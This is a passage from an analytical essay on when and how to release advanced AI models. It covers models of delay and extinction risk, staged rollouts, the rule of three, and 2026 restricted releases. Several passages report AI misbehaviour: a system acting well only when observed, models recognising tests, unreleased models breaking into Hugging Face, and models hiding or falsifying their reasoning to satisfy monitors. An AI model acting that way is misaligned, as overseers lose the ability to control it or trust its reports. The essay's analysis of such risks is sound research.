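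A more serious problem for iterative deployment is that all four models treat the danger as one unknown fact about one technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology becomes steadily more capable, yet each year without a disaster still makes people more confident that it is safe. This is reasonable if OpenAI is right that developers learn from each system about the next. But if a new model can do harmful things that no earlier model could do, people learn much less from years of safely using the earlier ones. The four models assume that experience with earlier systems carries over to later ones, so they can't settle the dispute between OpenAI and its critics.

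These models also assume clearer evidence than is usually available. In Gans's model, a harm is unmistakable once it is discovered. In practice, people may argue for years about whether chatbots make students learn less, while schools come to depend on them. An AI system that behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed could also pass a long trial without revealing how it behaves unobserved. The models add up gains and losses, but they don't show how to treat a loss from which nobody recovers. Other economists have studied how much extinction risk is worth taking for growth, including Charles Jones and, in joint work, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

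None of the authors measured how much developers learn from use and how much from waiting. Developers could help by recording, for each serious fault, whether tests, staff, a small trial or the public found it first, and how long that took.

### Questions for a developer

A developer who says it must release a system to learn should first be able to say what it will learn. "How people use it" is too vague, but "whether the model gives dangerous advice to people in distress" is specific enough for someone to decide what to record and to ask whether a simulation or a group of volunteers could answer the question without a release.

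If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^30,000). In general, if a fault affects one user in N, the trial needs about 3N users. If users report only one case in ten, the trial in this example needs 300,000. These figures assume that people can recognise a case. For a harm that is also common without AI, such as depression, the developer needs to compare users with a similar group of people who don't have the system. A developer that wants a hundred million users should explain what it expects to learn from the last ninety-nine million. It may need them because the fault is extremely rare or because the effect appears only when nearly everyone uses the system. It may also simply want more customers, which is a legitimate aim but unrelated to learning.

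The developer should also say when it will know, because a harm that takes six months to appear will not show up in two weeks, even among a million users.

The developer should then decide what result would stop the release. Iterative deployment is worthwhile, according to thezvi, only if developers also learn from it when to stop. The developer should write the result down before the release, as a number where possible, because people who have already gained customers will find reasons to call a bad result acceptable. For example, it could promise to withdraw the model if more than three of the first 30,000 users receive advice that a panel of doctors judges dangerous. It should also name who will make that decision and say whether that person's pay depends on sales.

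## What delay costs

While a developer waits to learn more about a model, its customers go without it. They lose the difference between the new model and whatever they use in the meantime. Often the wait only postpones the benefit: a company that wants a new model to translate its archive can have the work done next year instead. Other benefits disappear for good. If a medical system would save 1,000 lives a year and its developer releases it a year late, 1,000 people die who would have lived, and the later release does nothing for them. (Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made an estimate of this kind for self-driving cars.)

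Delaying AI by a year does some harm, but most of the technology's benefits would still arrive a year later, so they shouldn't all be counted as losses. The dispute is sharpest over superintelligence, which could save people who would die during a delay but could also kill everyone if it is rushed.

### If future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an apparent argument for extreme haste. He supposes that people could eventually settle the ten trillion stars in the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, with 10 billion people around each. On those figures, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

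Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades, so delay would sacrifice far less of this future than extinction would. If the future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay gives up one part in 100 million of it, and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

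This gives people who may never exist the same weight as people who do, which many philosophers reject. It also leaves open which delays reduce the risk. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay. If those carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a superintelligence would end them, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about the same amount to offset this.

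### If only people alive today count

A ten-year delay means almost nothing to a civilisation that lasts a billion years, but some people alive today would die during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. About 62 million people die every year, and he supposes that a superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

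His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. If these stay constant, people live another 1/m0 years on average without it and 1/m1 years with it. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it brings more life, adjusted for quality, when

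(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which is the same as

x < 1 − q0·m1 / (q1·m0)

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years now and 1,400 years after a successful launch of superintelligence. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If life becomes longer but no better, launching beats never launching as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

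People can also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but that matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. After a little over nine years the risk has fallen to 19%, and one more year would gain about two points and lose about two, so it is time to launch. In general, Bostrom's best delay is

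t = (1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. (If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) When the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives the delay for a range of cases.

| Risk falls each year by | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
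| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | none | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from zero to 9.4 years and then falls to 1.7 years as research gets faster. When research is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die during that year. Very fast research soon makes the risk so low that waiting longer adds little safety.

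These results depend heavily on what people value. In the table, when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less against the danger of dying soon. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

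The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another eight years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects another 60 does best to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

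### Quickly to capability, then a pause

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their research. He supposes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that.

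Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, and a month of work cuts it to 17%. That month lowers the risk by three percentage points, while deaths during the wait, at the rate in Bostrom's model, take away less than 0.2 points. Waiting a month several years earlier would have lost about as much and might have lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point. Bostrom therefore favours developing the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his calculations, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years.

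He would also end the pause based on test results rather than on a fixed date, which would stay the same whether the news was good or bad. The tests in his model are crude. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time, so developers could learn little from a good record about which one they had.

The advice holds only if the system is safe while its developer studies it. If the system can do serious harm at that stage, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, hurrying to reach it brings the harm sooner. The predicted burst of progress is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

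Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to pause when it would help. Badly written rules may keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Research may move to less careful developers or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. A short pause may turn into a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have reason to wait a few more decades.

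He thinks a leading developer that stops on its own avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 was voluntary. He does not estimate how likely any of the fourteen problems is, and some would be reasons against much more than pausing. For example, people may ignore a warning, see no disaster follow, and then not believe the next warning. That would be a reason never to warn anyone about an uncertain danger.

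### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient agrees to her own surgery, and if it fails, her family lives on. A company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse, and a failure could kill everyone. Waiting also imposes a choice on dying people who would gladly have taken the risk. Their interests should count, but they don't give a company the right to decide for everyone else.

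Another objection is that the model counts a launch as an improvement if it raises the average years of life, even if it kills most people. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, compared with 40 if nobody launches, so the launch would pass the model's test, though hardly anyone would accept that result.

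A defender can say that killing most people for the benefit of a few is worse than a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. But the first launch leaves about 240 million survivors who could rebuild, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. That gives anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing a reason to dislike the gamble even more. The 97% figure is the threshold for launching to raise average life expectancy, not the risk people ought to accept. Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

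The model also leaves out existing people's concern for future people, which can justify a longer delay even if the facts about AI stay the same. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people alive today is 9.4 years, which gives them an average of about 910 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%. If they cared only about humanity's survival, and other dangers carried the 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from the earlier example (m0 = 0.1%, m1 = 0), the same formula would give a delay of about 38 years and a risk at launch of just under 1%.

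Finally, people may not need superintelligence to live longer. Ordinary medical research, or AI systems built only for medicine, might slow ageing, and then fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer delay, but he treats it as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate its probability. He also assumes that everyone would share in the longer lives. If only the rich could afford them, most people would take the risk for little gain, and the average wouldn't show it.

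### How much risk is wealth worth?

Without longer lives, the case for taking large risks is much weaker. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

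value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The left side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when the left side reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead use formulas in which well-being has a ceiling. Under one common formula, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Under that formula, infinite wealth would raise well-being only from six units to seven, so it could never justify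 a risk above one in seven.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to five and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes with the risk. He also points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more.

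His main exception is for longer lives. If AI also lowers death rates, its benefits and dangers are both measured in lives, and people may reasonably accept much larger risks. So a well-supported forecast that AI will cure ageing would do a great deal to justify haste, while a forecast that it will make us rich does little.

Jones's calculation leaves out the possibility that people could make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) added that possibility in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. In August 2025 he found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

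### Growth as a way out of danger

Waiting can also prolong a dangerous period. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might make humanity safer in the long run, and later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that richer societies spend more on safety because they value survival more and extra consumption less. So although faster growth may raise the danger in each year, it makes people rich enough to pay for reducing it sooner. For example, a 2% yearly risk of disaster over ten years gives an 18% chance of disaster, while a 1% yearly risk over 40 years gives a 33% chance.

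This works for risks that persist from year to year, such as war between nuclear powers. It works much less well for a danger that comes with each new AI system, because going faster leaves less time to prepare for the same systems. It also requires governments to spend their new wealth on safety soon enough.

Clancy asks whether a one-year pause in all science would be worthwhile if science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. A pause would delay that danger by a year, so people would live with it for one year less, but they would also get every later discovery a year late. He estimates that a year of science raises a future person's lifetime well-being by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life.

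Imagine a parent who wants the best for a child and a grandchild, and whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. If the extra yearly risk of death is d, the year of science costs 2d, because the child's death would also prevent the grandchild's life. Only the grandchild is born late enough to enjoy the benefits. The two sides balance when

2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which makes d about 0.2%. Clancy's preferred, more detailed model puts the figure at 0.12%. Forecasts from a large tournament imply an extra risk between 0.002% and 0.04%, well below either number, so on these terms science should continue.

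The result is much less certain if the viruses could end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the tournament's subject experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than its superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make speeding up science a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy is inclined to prefer, it is a mistake only for someone who values the future vastly more than that. He left out AI risks, partly because companies rather than universities do most of the leading AI work.

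### Does delay store up a larger jump?

Opponents of a pause often argue that it makes later progress more sudden. Chips keep improving while developers can't use them for training, and the unused capacity, called an *overhang*, goes into the next model all at once. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, and the computing power it can afford doubles every year. After a four-year pause, its next model could use 16 times as much computing power as its last one, and people would have had no experience with the models in between. In its 2023 statement of plans, OpenAI gave a smaller overhang as one reason to prefer developing AGI early.

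Regulators could avoid this by making developers resume in steps, for instance by letting them double their computing power every three months. In the example, developers would reach the computing power that the chips allow after about 16 months, having built several intermediate models along the way. A pause would probably also reduce the overhang, since companies buy fewer chips when they can't use them.

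Not all progress accumulates during a pause. Suppose half of it comes from better chips and half from developers' experiments with new models, and only the experiments stop. A one-year pause then stores up six months of progress. Developers still reach each later level six months later than they would have, but they may pass through the first six months' worth quickly. Whether the extra time now justifies the faster progress afterward depends on when time is most useful. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most once they have the real system, an early pause may use up time that would be more useful later.

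The overhang argument is about stopping training. If a company keeps training but pauses releases for a year, its customers may still get a year's progress all at once when releases resume. The company could avoid that by releasing some of the weaker models it builds in the meantime, provided they are safe enough, and holding back the strongest.

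## How large each release step should be

Once a developer decides to release a model, it has to choose how many people get it first, how long to watch them, and how many to add next. The developer should make most of these choices before anyone uses the model.

### The procedure

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers patients' medical questions. It could release the assistant in six steps:

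1. Choose a first group that is small but includes the people the assistant is most likely to harm. Doctors would spot bad advice that patients might follow, so a trial with doctors alone would make the assistant look safer than it is.
2. State the harm to watch for, such as advice that leads a patient to put off urgent treatment, and name the people who will judge each case.
3. Set the number of uses and the waiting time separately. The number depends on how rare the harm could be, and the time depends on how slowly it appears.
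4. Fix the result that would stop the release, and say who has the power to stop it.
5. Test withdrawal by switching the assistant off for a day. If the clinics in the trial can't answer their patients without it, the company isn't ready to add more clinics.
6. Enlarge the group if the results allow it, and go through the steps again, since new users will bring new uses.

How far to enlarge the group is partly a matter of arithmetic.

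### The rule of three

A developer that has seen no harm in n uses can't conclude that harm never happens. If each use has a chance p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. At any higher rate of harm, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a harmful case. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n harmless uses, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. (RAND's estimate of how far self-driving cars must drive to prove their safety rests on the same arithmetic.)

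| Uses without harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 30 |

The upper limit on the rate of harm rises to about 4.7/n if one of n uses causes harm, and to about 7.8/n if three do. A developer that promises to stop after more than three harmful cases in 30,000 uses may therefore go ahead with a rate as high as 1 in 3,900.

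A developer can also use the rule to choose the size of the next step. If n uses have caused no harm and the next step adds k times as many, that step could cause up to 3k harms. So the developer should first decide how many harms of this kind it could accept in one step. The table shows what follows if no harm appears at any step.

| Harms acceptable in one step | Uses to add, compared with uses so far | Steps from 10,000 to 100 million uses |
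|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 times as many | 4 |
| 3 | the same number | 14 |
| 1 | a third as many | 33 |
| 0.01 | 1/300 as many | about 2,800 |

For rude answers, a developer could accept 30 cases and expand the release tenfold at each step. For an error that could kill a patient, even one expected case may be too many. The last row is for a disaster of which the developer will accept only a 1% chance in each step. At one step a week, the release would take 53 years, so no practical number of harmless uses can show that the release is safe enough. The developer needs other evidence, such as an understanding of why the model can't cause the disaster, or proof that it lacks the necessary abilities.

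These are worst cases. The true rate is probably lower, and a developer that notices the first harm at once and stops will cause fewer harms.

### When a clean record misleads

A developer often won't notice harm at once. Suppose people use a model a million times a day, one use in 3,333 causes harm, and the harm takes 30 days to appear. By the first report, the model will have harmed about 9,000 people. Adding users to the trial would not have brought that report sooner.

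The rule also assumes that the future will resemble the trial, which isn't true when people are trying to cause harm. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run one line of code in the video program FFmpeg five million times without catching a flaw. By the rule of three, such tests would catch the flaw less than once in 1.7 million runs. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found it, 16 years after it appeared. An attacker who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards can likewise use it repeatedly and share it with others, so the rate of harm may rise suddenly.

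First users are often unusual too. A bank's security team will not ask a model the questions a lonely teenager would. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's Argon recognises tests much more often than the company's earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

Finally, the uses may not be independent. If 20 law firms each run 500 nearly identical contracts through a model, the developer has 10,000 uses but may have learned little more than it would from 20. After 20 harmless uses, the rate of harm could still be as high as 14%.

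### A fault sent everywhere at once

Software companies have long released new versions to a small group first. They might send one to 1% of machines, compare crashes with those on machines running the old version, and widen the release over hours or days. Google Play lets Android developers choose the percentage and halt the release if something goes wrong.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, left out this stage on 19 July 2024. It sent a new configuration file to every online Windows computer running a recent version of its Falcon software. The file relied on 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing input from memory it wasn't allowed to access. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

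CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on its main program. But it sent these small files to everyone at once, because they help the program recognise new attacks and customers are exposed until they get them. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't rule out waiting an hour. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have known within minutes.

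Several earlier files of the same type had run on millions of computers that spring without causing trouble. But they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read that input, and running them did not test the part that later failed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so somebody had to repair each one by hand. If the company had rehearsed a withdrawal on a few crashed machines, it would have found this out beforehand. It later began releasing such files in stages.

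AI developers should also use stages to release the small, frequent changes they make to a model's instructions and filters. The waits between stages should usually be longer for these changes, because bad advice is much harder to notice than a crash.

### The stages of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, is the best-known early example of a staged release in AI. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones later.

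| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to selected researchers before publishing them. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and it built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text.

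This differs from the procedure above, because OpenAI published the weights of a larger model at each stage for anyone to download. It could stop at any stage, but it could not withdraw a version it had already released. It also could not keep the technology to itself, as two researchers from Brown University showed in August when they published their own copy of the full-sized model.

GPT-2's staged release showed that nine months of waiting can produce useful findings when a developer gives outsiders access and specific questions to study. It can't show that releasing a model in stages prevents harm, because GPT-2 proved fairly harmless.

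### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, developers began to choose their first users based on what those users could protect. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It withheld the model from everyone else because, it said, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The partners were supposed to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

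By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software. The maintainers had confirmed repairs to 97. At about two repairs a day, the rate since April, the rest would take almost two more years. Maintainers may have become faster since, but a head start of a few months is too short if repairs take years.

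Outsiders have found it hard to check the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected that something was wrong with the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for a security company, found that Anthropic did not update its public list of flaws from May until the project was nearly five months old. There are good reasons to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but Anthropic could have published the number repaired each week without helping any attacker.

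In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company would not release the model widely until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse. It would also have been sensible to wait until the owners of the software had repaired a stated share of the flaws.

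Anthropic then separated access to the model from access to its riskier functions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, while Fable is for wider use and has safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so most scientists lose very little by using Fable. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to the advanced functions.

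This lets a developer take a large step with most of a model's abilities and a small one with the rest. But it depends heavily on the safeguards, because if someone finds a reliable way around them, access to the dangerous abilities goes from a few hundred vetted organisations to the whole public in one step. In April, Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker model, where a failure would do less harm, and other developers could do the same.

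Anthropic also had an unplanned test of withdrawal when it suspended Mythos 5. It restored the model to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it. A developer can suspend and restore a hosted model fairly easily when it has a few hundred customers, though Anthropic still had to apologise for the disruption.

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September, releasing the model to selected organisations first and reserving the full cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so access did not widen at every step. By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz (2026) was discussing early user reactions in *AI #195*.

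Google moved fastest, giving Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to members of its Fairwind Program, which vets organisations such as governments and healthcare providers. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that only approved teams could use the model and that they could not share or resell their access. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that early testing found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software hospitals use worldwide. Google said it would use the testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before expanding access.

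Two weeks later Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers worldwide, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported. Free users still had to wait. Google can identify paying customers more easily if they misuse the model, but ability to pay is a poor guide to who would be harmed by it.

Two weeks is long enough to find some software flaws and some weaknesses in the safeguards, but too short to find harms that take months to appear. Google had been unable to rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google reported that the results of its simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure Mowshowitz. He observes that developers increasingly run many tests and judge the results as a whole.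 He thinks this works in a company that takes safety seriously and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. A numerical stopping rule would help outsiders tell these companies apart.

### Internal use as the first stage

A model's first users are usually its developer's own staff, so a staged release should begin with them. They are few, but they may run thousands of copies of the model at once and let it work on the company's code and computers and on training the next model. Serious harm can begin at this stage, as it did when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

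A developer could start by giving the model to one team on isolated computers and watching for any action outside the model's instructions. It could then expand both the number of staff using the model and the model's permissions. For example, the model might first only read the company's code, then suggest changes, then make changes that a person has approved, and only much later make changes without approval. The developer should also test whether its researchers can still work without the model.

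By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether their strongest models should ever leave this stage. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills, for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

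Her sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so her reporting doesn't show how common such views are. But neither company disputed the problem in its reply, as she reported it. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

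Anthropic is right about this, because keeping a model inside the company protects much better against criminals than against a model that acts against its instructions. Criminals can't use the model unless someone steals the weights, but the developer's staff often give it more access than any customer would. Mills' sources mostly described models acting against their instructions, so their evidence supports restricting internal use or pausing training more than it supports using the models only inside the companies.

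A middle course is to offer the models' abilities through narrower products for business, science and mathematics, a proposal described in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A customer might then receive a proof or a chemical design without being able to give the model any other task. This would make misuse harder, but the company would still be running the full model internally.

### What the public loses

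People outside the companies miss out on any benefits the strongest models could offer them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, though mathematicians are still debating what it achieved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that one research run at Anthropic generated 31 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in 36 hours. A customer on a $200 monthly plan could get about three million in that time, from a weaker model.

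Some benefits reach the public anyway. People can read a proof without using the model that helped write it, and they are safer when a hospital repairs its software. But a patient with a rare disease, or a small firm with an unusual problem, benefits only if somebody inside the company thinks to work on it.

If only employees use a model, the public also loses the chance to find faults such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed. Nobody outside the company can then check its account of the model, and employees may have to choose between their jobs and speaking out. After Mills' report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

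Keeping models internal gives their owners an advantage over everyone else. A company with sole access to the best model could compete with its own customers or use the model to build a better one, and voters would have little idea how far ahead it was.

The outside testing that Amodei wants the law to require could reduce some of these losses without a public release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four dangers the testing should cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If testers examined models when the companies' own staff first began to use them, and published their findings, the public would at least know what the companies had built.

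## When accidents teach and when they do not

People who favour early release often say that accidents are useful feedback. An accident can make later systems safer, but only if it meets five conditions:

1. People survive it and can still correct the system.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Investigators trace it to its real cause.
4. The findings reach other organisations that could make the same mistake.
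5. The change that follows lasts.

If an accident doesn't meet every one of these conditions, it still does harm, but people learn little from it. If 100 accidents are survivable and each of the other four conditions independently holds 80% of the time, only about 41 accidents will lead to a lasting improvement across the industry (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41).

### Do organisations learn from failure?

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. The more failures an organisation had behind it, the more likely its next launch was to succeed. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the knowledge faded more slowly. One likely reason is that people put more effort into explaining a failure than a success. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission went through 30,000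 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

This finding may partly reflect how researchers usually test for learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that, in simulations with random data, the usual test regularly found strong evidence of learning where there was none. Suppose each launch in a long series has a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before, and the series is cut after every failure. Each piece is then a run of successes ending in a failure, simply because of where the cuts fall. The usual test in effect compares launches within each piece. The failure always comes last, when the count of successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely and past failures seem to make it less likely.

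The same paper then applied a test without this flaw to 111,719 American liver transplants. Hospitals did no better after a patient died within a day of the operation. The next patient's risk of dying that soon was about 0.7 percentage points higher (the average risk was 1.1%), perhaps because a hospital's bad spells last longer than one operation. Madsen and Desai's result on rockets is weaker evidence than it looks, though they could still be right.

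Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents teach the most. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety by the index

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with only one kind of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common kinds scores 1.39. Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety within accidents went with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four.

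Looking at different kinds of incidents together might reveal a cause they share. An airline executive gave an example. A pilot at his airline had taken off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, mechanics forgot to replace some covers, and both engines of another plane lost oil in flight. Each case looked like individual carelessness, but when the airline considered them together, it found that its own pressure to depart on time had made everyone hurry. An AI developer could miss a shared cause if it treats flattery as a problem for one team and a security breach as a problem for another.

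The criticism of the usual test applies less strongly to Haunschild and Sullivan's study, because they used only the previous three years of accidents and were mainly interested in what caused them. But the benefit went mostly to specialist airlines, which flew few types of plane. Airlines with mixed fleets learned instead from other companies' experience and from better technology. If large AI developers resemble the airlines with mixed fleets, they have a lot to gain from reading each other's accident reports.

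Flying has become much safer since the 1950s. American Airlines had about 25 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and about four in the early 1980s. Arnold Barnett of MIT has estimated that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts account for some of this improvement, so learning from crashes does not explain all of it.

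Still, aviation meets the five conditions unusually well. A crash destroys one plane and leaves the rest of the fleet flying. Nobody can overlook it, and flight recorders usually survive. Independent investigators publish what they find, and regulators can order a change to every plane of the same type. Even so, one airline doesn't always learn from another. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that in 1995 British Airways had recommended changes to one of the aircraft's parts, and that Air France had not made them.

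### Near misses that look like success

Near misses should be the least harmful way to learn about a danger, but people often take them as proof that the system is safe. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen advises organisations to learn from smaller, less damaging mistakes.

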